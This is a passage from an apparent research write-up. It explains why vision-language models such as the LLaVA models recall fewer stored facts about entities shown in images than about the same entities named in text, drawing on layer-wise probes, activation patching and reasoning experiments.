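| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 46 |

The three LLaVA models could name the entity but often couldn't supply facts that their text models had stored. File retrieval allows for this kind of recognition without recall. Ferrando and colleagues used their features for known names to add a false recognition signal, but the LLaVA models showed this pattern without one.

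The timing of recognition explains much of the gap. To find out when the picture models identify an entity, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell what an image showed. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly until the middle to late layers, which come after the early MLP layers that would have supplied the facts. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the classifiers did well from the first layers on. The images came from 50 ImageNet categories, such as breeds of dog, so the results show when a model recognises a kind of thing and only suggest when it recognises a specific entity, such as a particular glacier.

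For each LLaVA model, the researchers then took 100 questions that it answered incorrectly and the text model answered correctly. They saved the outputs of the text model's early MLP layers at the entity's name and inserted them into the LLaVA model, which corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average. Inserting them at random positions corrected 16 per cent, and Biran and colleagues' method of returning later vectors to earlier layers corrected 13 per cent.

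The comparison with random positions somewhat favours the method, because the method chose the position where the inserted outputs seemed most likely to move the picture model towards the text model's answer. The experiment also can't distinguish a missing key from missing contents, because the inserted outputs already include the attributes that the early layers retrieve for the name, so the picture model didn't have to look them up. To test for a missing key, one could insert only the vector that enters those layers and let the picture model's own MLP layers retrieve the attributes.

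Written reasoning comes closer to such a test. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of the text and passes through every layer, starting with the first. With reasoning, Pixtral-12B more than made up its loss, and LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered over half of the gap to its text model's original score. But reasoning also improved the text-only models, and LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't benefit.

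Both Gemma-3 models were as accurate with pictures as with text, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did slightly better with pictures than its text model did with names. Gemma was trained on images and text together from the start, while the Qwen models had unusually extensive training on images after learning from text. Some of the other models trained on both from the start, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, lost only about 5 per cent of their accuracy with pictures.

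In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same early and late layers mattered for pictures as for names. One would expect this if both led to the same file, but the model could also use the same layers to retrieve different stored information for each. Researchers could test this by changing the glacier's country using only its name. If the model then gave the new country for a photograph too, the name and the picture would share at least that entry.
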